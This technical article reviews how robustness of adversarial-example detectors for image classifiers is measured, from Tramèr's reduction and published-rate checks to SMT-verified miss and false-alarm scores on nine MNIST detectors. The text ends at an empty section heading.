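The verifier learned to give attacked images their correct labels, so the best of the five detectors is a classifier trained to be robust. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that robust detection and robust classification are closely related in general. The proof requires a measure that covers the base classifier and the detector together.

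Let f be the whole system. For each input, it gives either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. If x is a clean input with correct label y, and d is the chosen distance, the robust risk with detection at radius ε is

R_det(ε) = P[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Robust risk with detection is the share of inputs for which the system misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or misclassifies some altered version within the radius without rejecting it. Suppose the system mislabels 5 of 100 clean images and rejects another 4. If 11 of the remaining images can be altered within the radius to cause an undetected error, the robust risk with detection is 20%. A detector that rejects everything has a risk of 100%, so a designer can't keep lowering the figure by flagging more inputs.

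For a classifier g that can't reject inputs, the robust risk R_g(ε) is the share of inputs with at least one misclassified point within distance ε of them, counting the clean input. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk, whether or not the classifier has a detector.

### From a robust detector to a slow robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem is that anyone who has a system f with robust risk R_det(ε) can build a classifier g, without a reject option, whose robust risk at half the radius is no higher:

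R_g(ε/2) ≤ R_det(ε)

Given an input z, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f gives a label, give the same label.
2. If f rejects z, search within ε/2 of z for a point z′ that f doesn't reject, and give the label of z′.
3. If no such point exists, give a random label.

To see why this works, take a clean image x on which f is robust. Then f gives x the correct label y, and for every point within ε of x, f either labels it y or rejects it. Let z be any altered version of x within ε/2 of x.

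- If f doesn't reject z, its label must be y, because z is within ε of x.
- If f rejects z, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and f doesn't reject x.
- The search may find a point z′ other than x. But d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so z′ is also within ε of x. Since f doesn't reject z′, its label must be y.

So g labels every point within ε/2 of x correctly. It can fail only on images where f was not robust, which proves the inequality. On clean images, g copies every label that f gives, so it makes no more errors than f if f's rejections count as errors.

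The same idea appears in error-correcting codes. If a receiver can detect any pattern of up to ten errors in a message, any two valid messages must differ in more than ten places. The receiver can then correct up to five errors by choosing the nearest valid message.

A similar construction works in the other direction. It turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector by rejecting any input z if some point within ε/2 of z gets a different label. Suppose the detector accepts a wrongly labelled z within ε of a clean image x. Every point within ε/2 of z then has the same wrong label, including the midpoint between z and x. That midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so it may lose considerable accuracy on clean images.

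The classifier g is too slow for practical use, so the theorem doesn't give a practical way to turn a good detector into a robust classifier. Step 2 searches a space with one dimension for every colour value in the image, and nobody has an efficient method for neural networks that always finds an unrejected point when one exists.

Tramèr argues that it matters anyway, pointing to evidence that today's robust classifiers are limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power. Since g needs no more data than the detector did, a claim of robust detection at 8/255 should then seem as surprising as the same claim for classification at 4/255. If computing power were the limit, a slow classifier that beat today's would not be very surprising. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether slow computation could make classifiers more robust, and someone who thinks it could has less reason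 to doubt the detector.

### Checking published detection rates

Few designers report robust risk with detection, but most report rates that put a limit on it. Let F be the false-alarm rate, M the miss rate and E the base classifier's ordinary error on clean inputs. The system fails on an input only if the classifier gets the clean input wrong, the detector flags it, or some altered version becomes an undetected error. The share of inputs with at least one of these problems can't exceed the sum of the three shares, so

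R_det(ε) ≤ F + M + E

The sum may be too high because it counts an input twice if, for example, the classifier gets it wrong and the detector also flags it.

Tramèr applied the bound to 14 published detectors and compared each result with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the radius. For 12 of them, the reported rates implied a more robust classifier than any known at the time. For example, in 2021 Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a miss rate of at most 19% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20% at a Euclidean radius of 4.0. The classifier's ordinary error was 5%. If these figures are right, the robust risk with detection is at most 44%, which implies a slow classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a radius of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at that radius.

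The same detector's results on handwritten digits were even less plausible. The radius there was 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another and stay within the limit.

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is true of most of the 12, but one CIFAR-10 detector implied a robust accuracy of only 43%, compared with 36% for the best known classifier, and one ImageNet detector implied 7%, compared with 5%.

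The bound holds only if M is a worst-case miss rate, meaning the share of inputs with at least one undetected error anywhere within the radius. Most of the 14 designers had measured miss rates on fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their figures as estimates of the worst case. His survey therefore shows that the miss rates reported by the 12 are probably far below the worst-case rates. It doesn't prove that any of the 12 made a breakthrough or reported a false number.

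Yun and colleagues' detector shows how the check works. Its base classifier had an ordinary error of 7.5%, and the detector missed 0.7% of PGD attacks aimed only at the classifier, at a 5% false-alarm rate. If 0.7% were the worst-case miss rate, the bound would imply a classifier with about 87% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best figure Tramèr gives for that radius is 79%, so there was reason for suspicion even without the direct attacks, which reduced the system's accuracy to between 21% and 34%.

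Using the miss rate under direct attack, the sum for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is 5.6% + 57.2% + 7.0%, or about 70%. The implied robust accuracy at 4/255 is 30%, which is well below 79% and so gives no cause for suspicion.

However, a detector can pass this check without being robust. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two in the survey that implied nothing remarkable, with 66% against 79%, yet Tramèr and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 0%. The comparison is more reliable for certified detectors, whose miss rates are proven. One had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% of a certified classifier at 4/255.

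### Measuring the classifier and detector together

When a designer adds a detector to a classifier that is already fairly robust, it is tempting to work out the system's accuracy from two separate measurements. If the classifier labels a share A of attacked images correctly, and the detector flags a share D of all attacked images, the system should handle

D + (1 − D)A

of them. This formula assumes that the detector is equally likely to flag an image whether the classifier gets it right or wrong. Yun and colleagues tested the assumption by attaching their detector to three classifiers trained to resist attacks. They measured each combined system under a direct attack.

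| Classifier correct (A) | Detector flags (D) | Estimate from the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| 12.7% | 63.7% | 68.3% | 74.6% |
| 55.9% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% |

The formula was off by 3.4, 6.2 and 5.0 percentage points. It underestimated the systems with the two weaker classifiers, where the detector was more likely to flag images that the classifier got wrong. It overestimated the system with the most robust classifier because the detector flagged many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

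The detection rate on misclassified images alone, calculated from the same figures, is 76% and 71% for the systems with the weaker classifiers and 62% for the one with the most robust classifier. With the most robust classifier, the detector flagged the largest share of all attacked images but the smallest share of misclassified ones.

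## The case for verified scores

If a solver proves that no undetected error lies within a certain radius of an image, every attack that stays within that radius will fail on that image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Scores based on proof also do not depend on the attacker's skill, so two laboratories that run a solver on the same networks, images and radius should get the same answers. Joosse proposed such scores partly because a test set made with one attack favours detectors that have learned to recognise that attack, whereas a solver starts from clean images and needs no attacks.

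Hiding the gradient, as SafetyNet does with its code of zeros and ones, doesn't help a detector against a solver, because the solver can check the cases above and below the threshold separately.

A solver can also supply the worst-case miss rate that Tramèr had to estimate in his check of published detectors.

### Two scores

Suppose a researcher has n clean test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. Let c(x) be the class that the base classifier picks, and let D(x) be 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it passes it. For a distance d and radius ε, Joosse's two scores are

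M(ε) = (1/n) · #{ i : some x′ with d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε has c(x′) ≠ yᵢ and D(x′) = 0 }

F(ε) = (1/n) · #{ i : some x′ with d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε has c(x′) = yᵢ and D(x′) = 1 }

where # means "the number of". The verified miss score, M(ε), is the share of clean test inputs with at least one misclassified, unflagged point within the radius. The verified false-alarm score, F(ε), is the share with at least one correctly classified but flagged point within the radius. Lower is better for both.

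A single original image can count against a detector in both scores. Within 0.002 of one handwritten "6", Joosse's solver found an image that the classifier labeled a "7" and the detector did not flag. Within the same distance, it also found an image that the classifier still labeled a "6" but the detector flagged.

The verified false-alarm score is stricter than the ordinary false-alarm rate, which is measured only on the clean images. A high score means the detector might reject a slightly noisier scan of a digit it would otherwise accept. The score can also be used to identify a detector that flags everything, because such a detector would score 100% on any set of images the classifier labels correctly.

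The verified miss score is closely related to robust risk with detection. That measure counts an input if the detector flags the clean version or if an undetected error lies within the radius. A clean input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector passes is already an undetected error, at distance zero. So if A is the ordinary false-alarm rate on the same test inputs,

M(ε) ≤ R_det(ε) ≤ M(ε) + A

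Unlike in Tramèr's bound, the classifier's ordinary error doesn't need a separate term here, because M(ε) already includes the errors that get past the detector.

### Turning networks into equations

Joosse computed the scores with an SMT solver. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". In this use, the solver receives a list of variables that can be any real number and a list of linear equations and inequalities. It either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. For example, x = 8 and y = 6 satisfy

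x ≤ y + 2, y ≥ 5, y < 9

If someone adds x ≥ 12, then y must be at least 10, which contradicts y < 9. The solver can derive this contradiction without trying any particular numbers.

Joosse encodes an image by giving each pixel one variable. If the pixel's clean value is p, its variable must lie between p − ε and p + ε. These bounds are linear, which is one reason to use the largest-pixel distance, since a Euclidean radius would involve squares.

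Each hidden unit of the network then gets two variables. The first, a, is the weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, which is a linear equation. The second, r, is the unit's output. The units in Joosse's networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, a). That function isn't linear, but it consists of two linear pieces:

- off: a ≤ 0 and r = 0;
- on: a ≥ 0 and r = a.

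The solver can consider the two cases separately. Here is an invented example with two pixels, p and q, one ReLU and two classes. The clean image has p = 0.5 and q = 0.25, and the radius is 0.1. A miss query has these constraints:

- The pixels stay within the radius: 0.4 ≤ p ≤ 0.6 and 0.15 ≤ q ≤ 0.35.
- The unit computes a = p − q − 0.2 and r = max(0, a).
- The classifier picks the wrong class, which it does when r > 0.2.
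- The detector passes the image, which it does when p ≤ 0.52.

In the "off" case, r is 0, so it can't exceed 0.2. In the "on" case, p − q − 0.2 must exceed 0.2, so p must exceed q + 0.4. Since q is at least 0.15, p must exceed 0.55, but the detector passes only images with p ≤ 0.52. Neither case allows an undetected error, so this image has none within the radius.

The classifier makes errors here, for instance at p = 0.6 and q = 0.15, but the detector flags all of them. It also raises a false alarm at p = 0.55 and q = 0.25, where r is only 0.1 and the classifier is right. If this were the whole test set, the verified miss score would be 0% and the verified false-alarm score would be 100%.

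A real detector may itself be a neural network. Joosse encodes it in the same way and sets its inputs equal to the classifier's pixels, hidden activations or final scores, depending on where the detector is attached. A final inequality fixes the detector's decision by requiring either the "adversarial" or the "clean" output to be larger. A linear support vector machine used as a detector needs no extra variables, because it flags an input when a single weighted sum exceeds zero.

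Joosse's largest detector has two hidden layers of 32 units and is attached to the classifier's hidden layer. The combined system has 988 variables, 784 of them for pixels. It has 96 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, so checking every combination could require 2⁹⁶ cases, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

Marabou, the solver Joosse used, avoids most of this work. It builds on an earlier method called Reluplex, which tracks the lowest and highest values that each variable can take. If a unit's sum can never fall below zero within the radius, the solver can ignore the "off" case. In the two-pixel example, a radius of 0.1 allows a to range from −0.15 to 0.25, so both cases need checking. A radius of 0.02 allows only 0.01 to 0.09, so the unit is always on. Small radii therefore make queries easier, and Joosse found that larger ones quickly slowed the solver down.

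### Nine queries for a miss, one for a false alarm

To label a "6" correctly, a digit classifier must score class 6 higher than each of the other nine classes. These nine inequalities must all hold at once, so they fit into a single query. A false-alarm query searches for a point within the radius that satisfies all nine and that the detector flags.

An error is harder to express because Joosse's constraints can be joined by "and" but not by "or". The classifier mislabels the "6" if class 0 has the highest score, or class 1 does, and so on through the nine wrong digits. The workaround is to make nine copies of the whole query, each requiring a different wrong digit to have the highest score. If any copy has a solution, there is an undetected error near the image. To rule out an error, the solver has to show that none of the nine copies has a solution.

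Testing each detector on 200 images takes 200 false-alarm queries and up to 1,800 miss queries. The number of miss queries can be lower because the solver can move on to the next image once it finds an undetected error.

### Distance to the nearest error

Carlini, Katz and colleagues had already used Reluplex to measure robustness in 2017, but they were studying a classifier without a detector. As Joosse explains, they computed the distance from each clean input to the nearest adversarial example:

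ρ(x) = min { d(x, x′) : c(x′) ≠ y }

Each solver query covers one radius, so finding the distance from the image to the nearest error takes several queries. Suppose that distance is between 0 and 0.1. The researcher first tries a radius of 0.05. If the solver finds an error, the researcher next tries 0.025, and if it proves there is none, 0.075. Each step halves the remaining range, so seven steps narrow it to less than 0.001. Each step takes up to nine queries, one per copy, so an image can need up to 63, compared with up to nine for the verified miss score.

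Measuring the distance from each test image to the nearest undetected error takes extra work, but it gives the verified miss score at every radius. The score at a given radius is the share of test images whose distance is no greater than that radius.

Averaging the distances can hide failures, though. Suppose the nearest undetected error is at a distance of 0.001 for 90 of 100 images and 0.2 for the other ten. The average is then about 0.021, roughly ten times Joosse's radius of 0.002, even though 90% of the images fail within that radius.

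If the exact distance to the nearest error takes too long to compute, a researcher can still bound it. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* that a successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof that no error exists within some radius gives a lower bound.

### Queries that time out

A "satisfiable" result counts against the detector, because it means the solver found a point that meets all the constraints, such as an undetected error. "Unsatisfiable" means the solver proved that no such point exists. A query can also time out before the solver determines whether there is one.

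None of Joosse's queries took more than a minute, so timeouts don't affect those scores. They matter more for larger networks and radii. If the solver finds a failure near s of n inputs and can't decide t of them, then

s/n ≤ true score ≤ (s + t)/n

For a miss query with nine copies, an input is undecided if no copy is satisfiable and at least one timed out.

Leaving out the undecided inputs can change which system looks better. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues checked several digit classifiers that had no detectors. The table uses their counts for two of these classifiers at a radius of 0.05. The last three columns give the share of images with an error nearby under three ways of treating timeouts.

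| Network | Error found | None exists | Timed out | Timeouts count as safe | Timeouts left out | Timeouts count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 584 | 160 | 182 | 63.1% | 78.5% | 82.7% |
| Six layers | 507 | 102 | 231 | 60.4% | 83.3% | 87.9% |

The six-layer network looks more robust if timeouts count as safe, and less robust if they count as errors or are left out. Either network could actually be the more robust one. A cautious operator should use the upper limit, but a researcher comparing two detectors needs both limits, and can rank the detectors with certainty only if their ranges don't overlap.

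### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen. In both years, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters, or adjustable numbers, to 138 million, and Joosse's base classifier, with about 25,000, falls within that range.

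α,β-CROWN won in both years. It calculates limits on the values that each layer can produce, given the limits on the input. If these show that the correct class always has the highest score, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into cases, for example one with a ReLU "on" and one with it "off", and calculates tighter limits for each. It runs on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once. In 2026, it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%.

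The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some queries on the 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier, allow only one pixel to change. Another part of the competition used two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and allowed all 3,072 colour values to change. α,β-CROWN decided 160 of the 200 queries in that part within the limit of 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team had chosen these queries and left out those that an older, simpler version of its method could already prove.

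Even classifiers trained to make proofs easier can be slow to verify. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 queries, each limited to 1,000 seconds, on six such networks. About 5% timed out overall, but 14.3% did for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. At a radius of 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that this network was robust on 60.3% of test images, compared with 66.0% for a narrower one, which had 6.6% timeouts. The wider network could still be more robust, because the timed-out queries are undecided. Training for proofs at larger radii also lowers accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained for a radius of 8/255 labelled only about 57% of clean images correctly.

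None of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition is an adversarial detector. The closest are a malware classifier and a small sentence classifier, which its designers suggest could screen inputs for a larger system. Joosse's solver, Marabou, was not ranked in either year, so the competition results can't be used to compare it with newer solvers.

The tools could probably handle a classifier and detector together. One benchmark joins an image generator to a second network that evaluates its output, and another uses traffic-sign classifiers whose units produce only +1 or −1, much like SafetyNet's code. The competition's query format allows "or", so a researcher would no longer need to write nine copies, though the tool would still have to rule out all nine wrong classes. A version of the format introduced in 2026 allows several networks in one query.

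Building a specialised verifier may also have become easier. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, using an AI coding agent for two months. It decided 3,108 queries in the main track and had no recorded errors.

The main track recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from another tool and one from α,β-CROWN. A wrong "satisfiable" is easy to catch, because the tool has to supply the failing input and anyone can run the network on it. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is harder to notice, so one benchmark in the 2025 round consisted entirely of networks with planted errors that ordinary attacks struggle to find. Any tool that answered "unsatisfiable" on these networks probably had a bug. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make tools produce proofs that another program can check.

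Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they run a network. If two scores are almost equal, rounding can change which is higher. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may then fail for the program an operator uses, but only on inputs very close to a boundary.

### When failing points are rare

A verified miss score counts an image with one undetected error nearby the same as an image surrounded by them. Two detectors could both score 100% even if one fails on half of the points near each image and the other on one in a trillion. Joosse notes that an attacker may find it hard to reach an undetected error even if one exists within 0.002, depending on their computing power and knowledge of the network.

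Quantitative verification addresses this by measuring how common the failing points are. Baluta and colleagues call the share of points near an input that are adversarial examples its adversarial density. Their tool, PROVERO, tests random points and decides whether the density p is below a threshold θ that the user chooses. The user also sets a margin η and a permitted probability of error δ:

- if p ≤ θ, PROVERO answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
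- if p > θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

The obvious method is to test a fixed number of points and compare the share that fail with θ + η/2. This takes about 12 ln(1/δ)/η² points, or more than 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Baluta and colleagues estimate that testing that many points on one large image classifier would take over 1,083 GPU hours. PROVERO uses a series of statistical tests that usually need far fewer points, and Baluta and colleagues report that it can handle large networks within an hour.

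PROVERO needs only a network's outputs, so it also works when the weights are secret. Baluta and colleagues used it on classifiers, but it can estimate how often any property holds if the user can check that property at each sampled point. The user could check whether the classifier is wrong and the detector passes the input, so PROVERO could also measure the density of undetected errors.

A low density of undetected errors is weak protection against an attacker. Suppose an undetected error occurs only when 20 particular pixels are all in the top tenth of their permitted ranges. A tester who picks each pixel's value at random has a 0.1²⁰ chance of finding it, or one in 10²⁰, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. But if raising each of those pixels steadily increases the wrong class's score, an attacker who follows the gradient could find the error in a few steps.

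In practice, the density of errors and the ease of attack seem to be related. Baluta and colleagues found that the largest radius at which PROVERO could confirm a very low density correlated strongly with the size of change that well-known attacks needed. They caution that this radius isn't the same as the distance to the nearest error. In one of their illustrations, the classifier whose nearest error is farther away has more errors within the radius.

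Which of those two classifiers is better depends on how it is used. Some defences classify many randomly altered copies of an image and take the most common answer. They work better with the classifier that has fewer errors overall, because one bad point hardly affects the vote. Error density is also the more useful measure for random noise, such as that from a faulty camera sensor. But an attacker who searches for a weakness needs only one undetected error, and the verified miss score measures whether such errors exist.

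### Attacks outside the radius

A proof doesn't cover changes larger than its radius, and some of these are easy to make. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side can turn a black pixel at its edge white. That is a largest-pixel distance of about 1, or 500 times Joosse's radius, yet a person would hardly notice the difference. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object that the usual certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same within some distance of an input, are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They also warn that a company may neglect other protections if it believes its model is certified as secure, and that the result could be "security theater".

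Good verified scores have a serious limit because they may not hold at a larger radius. Bad scores stay at least as bad. A larger radius includes every point inside a smaller one, so neither verified score can fall as the radius grows. A verified miss score of 90% at 0.002 means at least 90% at every larger radius, but an operator can't infer the score at 0.01 from a score of 0% at 0.002.

Researchers can also verify robustness to other kinds of change. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers the images a camera would see as it moves or turns, and another covers slanted digits. Such proofs are still limited, as the movements in the camera benchmark can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

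Choosing a larger radius creates a different problem, because the network's new label for an altered image may be reasonable. Afzal and colleagues checked by hand the altered images that α,β-CROWN had found for two networks at a radius of 0.03. They judged the new label reasonable for 79 of 695 digits and 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 photographs. One altered "0", for example, also looked like a "6". Counting such cases as failures makes a detector look worse than it is.

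Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate shows only that the classifier gives nearby inputs the same label. It doesn't show whether that label is correct or whether an attacker has altered the input. A classifier that gives every input the same label would get a certificate for all of them. An adversarial example can also get one if the attacker has moved it far enough from the original.

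This objection applies to certificates for new inputs, whose correct labels nobody knows, but Joosse's scores use clean test images with known labels. A classifier that called every digit a "3" would be wrong on about 90% of them, and those images would all count as misses unless the detector flagged them and everything near them. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest possible adversarial example when the correct label is known and the classifier gets it right.

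Certificates can still help to screen new inputs if the attacker moves each image no more than a known radius ε. Suppose the classifier labels an original image correctly and the attacker changes the label by moving the image within that radius. The altered image can't have a certificate for radius ε, because the original is within ε of it and has a different label. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) therefore suggests flagging every input without a certificate, though this may also flag many unaltered inputs.

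Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. A published verified score carries much less of this risk because it is a single percentage for a whole test set. The solver's individual results are more sensitive because every "satisfiable" answer to a miss query comes with a working adversarial example.

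## Nine detectors scored both ways

Joosse trained nine detectors to protect one digit classifier, measured each on a test set of attacks, and then used a solver to compute both verified scores for each. The thesis lists the results for all nine, so anyone can check how well the test-set and verified scores agree.

### The classifier and the attacks

The base classifier has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and ten outputs. Joosse trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. It labelled 95.7% of the test images correctly. Larger networks are more accurate but harder to verify.

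Before any training, Joosse added random noise of between 0 and 0.2 to every pixel. In the original images, every pixel outside the digit is exactly 0, or pure black. Without the noise, a detector could score well just by checking whether the background is pure black, which would expose any attack that brightens it even slightly. Carlini and Wagner had warned about this problem with MNIST in 2017.

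All the attacks used the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation size of 0.1. Joosse kept an image only if the classifier labelled the original correctly and the attacked version incorrectly. The classifier labelled about 9,570 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 9,540 of those, failing on only about 30.

The test set contained 9,540 adversarial images and their 9,540 clean originals, and the training set contained 58,408 such pairs. Because the test set is half adversarial and half clean, accuracy is a fair summary of a detector's results on it.

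### Three detectors on three layers

Joosse used three types of detector:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM);
- a small network with one hidden layer of 10 units;
- a larger network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

The SVM is a simplified SafetyNet. It uses the activations directly instead of converting them to a binary code, and it can only separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The two networks resemble the detector of Metzen and colleagues but lack the training meant to make that detector more robust.

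Joosse trained three detectors of each type, one on the image's pixels, one on the classifier's 32 hidden activations, and one on its ten class scores. The detectors therefore differ greatly in size. The SVM that uses class scores has 11 adjustable numbers, while the larger network that uses pixels has 26,242, slightly more than the classifier it protects. Joosse didn't tune any of them for peak performance, because the aim was to compare measures.

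For the verified scores, Joosse drew 200 test images at random and used the same 200 for every detector. The solver searched for undetected errors and false alarms within a distance of 0.002 from each image, measured by the largest change to any pixel. The attacks in the test set were 50 times that size.

### The results

The table lists the detectors from most to least accurate. Missed attacks and false alarms are each out of 9,540 images. Verified misses and verified false alarms are the numbers of images, out of 200, with at least one such failure within 0.002.

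| Detector | Reads | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms | Verified misses | Verified false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Pixels | 0.9999 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Small network | Pixels | 0.9983 | 33 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Larger network | Hidden activations | 0.9785 | 222 | 189 | 196 | 7 |
| Small network | Hidden activations | 0.9456 | 614 | 424 | 193 | 16 |
| Larger network | Class scores | 0.9295 | 569 | 776 | 192 | 16 |
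| SVM | Pixels | 0.8926 | 1,132 | 917 | 192 | 49 |
| Small network | Class scores | 0.8772 | 1,086 | 1,257 | 183 | 34 |
| SVM | Hidden activations | 0.6992 | 3,249 | 2,491 | 116 | 95 |
| SVM | Class scores | 0.6219 | 3,384 | 3,831 | 175 | 38 |

The larger network that reads pixels made two mistakes on 19,080 test images, yet the solver found an undetected error near every one of the 200 images it checked. The SVM that reads hidden activations missed 34% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 26% of the clean images. It still had the fewest verified misses, 116, and the solver proved that the other 84 images had no undetected error within 0.002. The SVM also had the most verified false alarms.

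Accuracy falls from the top of the table to the bottom, and the number of verified misses falls or stays the same at every step except the last. An operator who chose the most accurate detector would have picked one of the two with the most verified misses.

Joosse doesn't report how many of the 200 images have an error within 0.002 when there is no detector, but all of them must, because an undetected error is always an error by the base classifier and two of the detectors had one near every image. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have 200 verified misses and no verified false alarms, the same scores as the two most accurate detectors.

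All nine detectors had more verified misses than verified false alarms. Joosse suggests that the detectors may be more likely to miss an attack than to flag a harmless image, but notes that the test-set results don't always fit this. On the test set, the three detectors that read class scores had more false alarms than missed attacks, while the other six had more missed attacks.

Each type of detector was most accurate when it read the pixels and least accurate when it read the class scores. Metzen et al. and Lu et al. had recommended reading deeper layers. Joosse thinks the results may differ because this classifier has only one hidden layer, while theirs were much deeper.

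### Two kinds of correlation

A correlation coefficient summarises how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Pearson's coefficient, the usual kind, is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores of detector i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the detectors. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1, and if they lie on a falling one, it is −1. A value near 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.

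Across the nine detectors, Joosse found a correlation of −0.804 between missed attacks on the test set and misses verified by the solver, so detectors that missed more attacks in testing tended to have fewer verified misses. For false alarms, the correlation between the test-set count and the verified count was 0.673, so the two methods gave broadly similar results.

Pearson's coefficient can be misleading if the relationship isn't a straight line or one point is far from the rest. Six of the nine detectors have between 192 and the maximum of 200 verified misses, so a straight line fits poorly.

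Spearman's rank correlation coefficient avoids this by replacing each score with its position in the ranking and applying the same formula to the positions. Tied detectors share the average of their positions. The two detectors with 200 verified misses, for example, would be eighth and ninth, so each gets 8.5. The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

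Joosse published only the first two Pearson coefficients in the next table. The other six figures are new calculations from the nine rows above.

| Scores compared | Pearson | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks and verified misses | −0.80 | −0.92 |
| False alarms and verified false alarms | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Missed attacks and false alarms | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Verified misses and verified false alarms | −0.91 | −0.92 |

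The rank correlations show that both relationships between the test-set and solver results are stronger than Joosse's figures suggest. Nine detectors make 36 pairs. In 31 pairs, the detector that missed fewer attacks on the test set had more verified misses. In three it had fewer, and two pairs were tied. For false alarms, the test set and the solver ranked 31 pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, and two pairs were tied.

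The Pearson coefficient for false alarms is lower mainly because of the SVM that reads class scores. This SVM raised the most false alarms on the test set, 3,831, but had only 38 verified false alarms. Without this detector, the coefficient would be 0.96.

The last two rows of the table compare scores of the same kind. On the test set, detectors that missed few attacks also raised few false alarms, so one detector could be best at both. On the verified scores, detectors that did well on misses did badly on false alarms. A designer who looked only at the test set would not see this trade-off.

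### How much nine detectors can show

A correlation from nine points is imprecise. The standard way to estimate its uncertainty starts by converting r to

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

For n independent points, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.41 when n is 9. The correlation of −0.804 gives z = −1.11, and 1.96 standard errors either side of that is −1.91 to −0.31. Converting back to r gives a 95% interval of −0.96 to −0.30. The same method gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.92 for false alarms. So the correlation for misses could be anything from weak to nearly perfect, and the correlation for false alarms could be close to zero.

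The negative correlation for misses holds whichever detector is removed, ranging from −0.79 to −0.96. The SVM that reads hidden activations contributes 64% of the numerator in Pearson's formula, but removing it strengthens the correlation to −0.93 because the other eight points lie closer to a line.

The correlation between missed attacks and verified misses is also negative within each type of detector (the three SVMs, the three small networks and the three larger networks) and among the three detectors that read each layer. With only three points in each group, this is a rough check that the result doesn't come from one type of detector or one layer.

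Even the wide intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the nine detectors are independent draws from a larger population. Joosse's detectors are three designs repeated on three layers of a single classifier, all trained on the same attacks, so we can't infer from them how detectors in general behave.

The sample of 200 images is less of a problem. The best verified miss score, 58%, has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the next best is 87.5%. However, the detectors with 192 to 196 verified misses are so close that another 200 images could easily reorder them.

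A more serious limit is that every attack in the training and test sets came from one method at one size, so the test set measures how well each detector recognises the attack it was trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* instead trained a detector on PGD attacks and tested it on four other kinds without retraining. Nobody knows how Joosse's detectors would have ranked on such a test.

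### One training run

Joosse trained the classifier and each detector only once. A "seed" is the number that fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its starting weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then tried to prove, for 100 test images, that no error existed within 0.007 of each image. The share of images for which they succeeded averaged 54.3% across the classifiers, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

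The spread was not due to the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. A second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, gave a much weaker correlation, as low as 0.311.

They studied classifiers without detectors, but Joosse's verified scores could vary in the same way. Retraining the nine detectors with new seeds might barely change their accuracies but considerably change their verified miss scores. A new base classifier could change all nine scores at once.

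### An unusually fragile classifier

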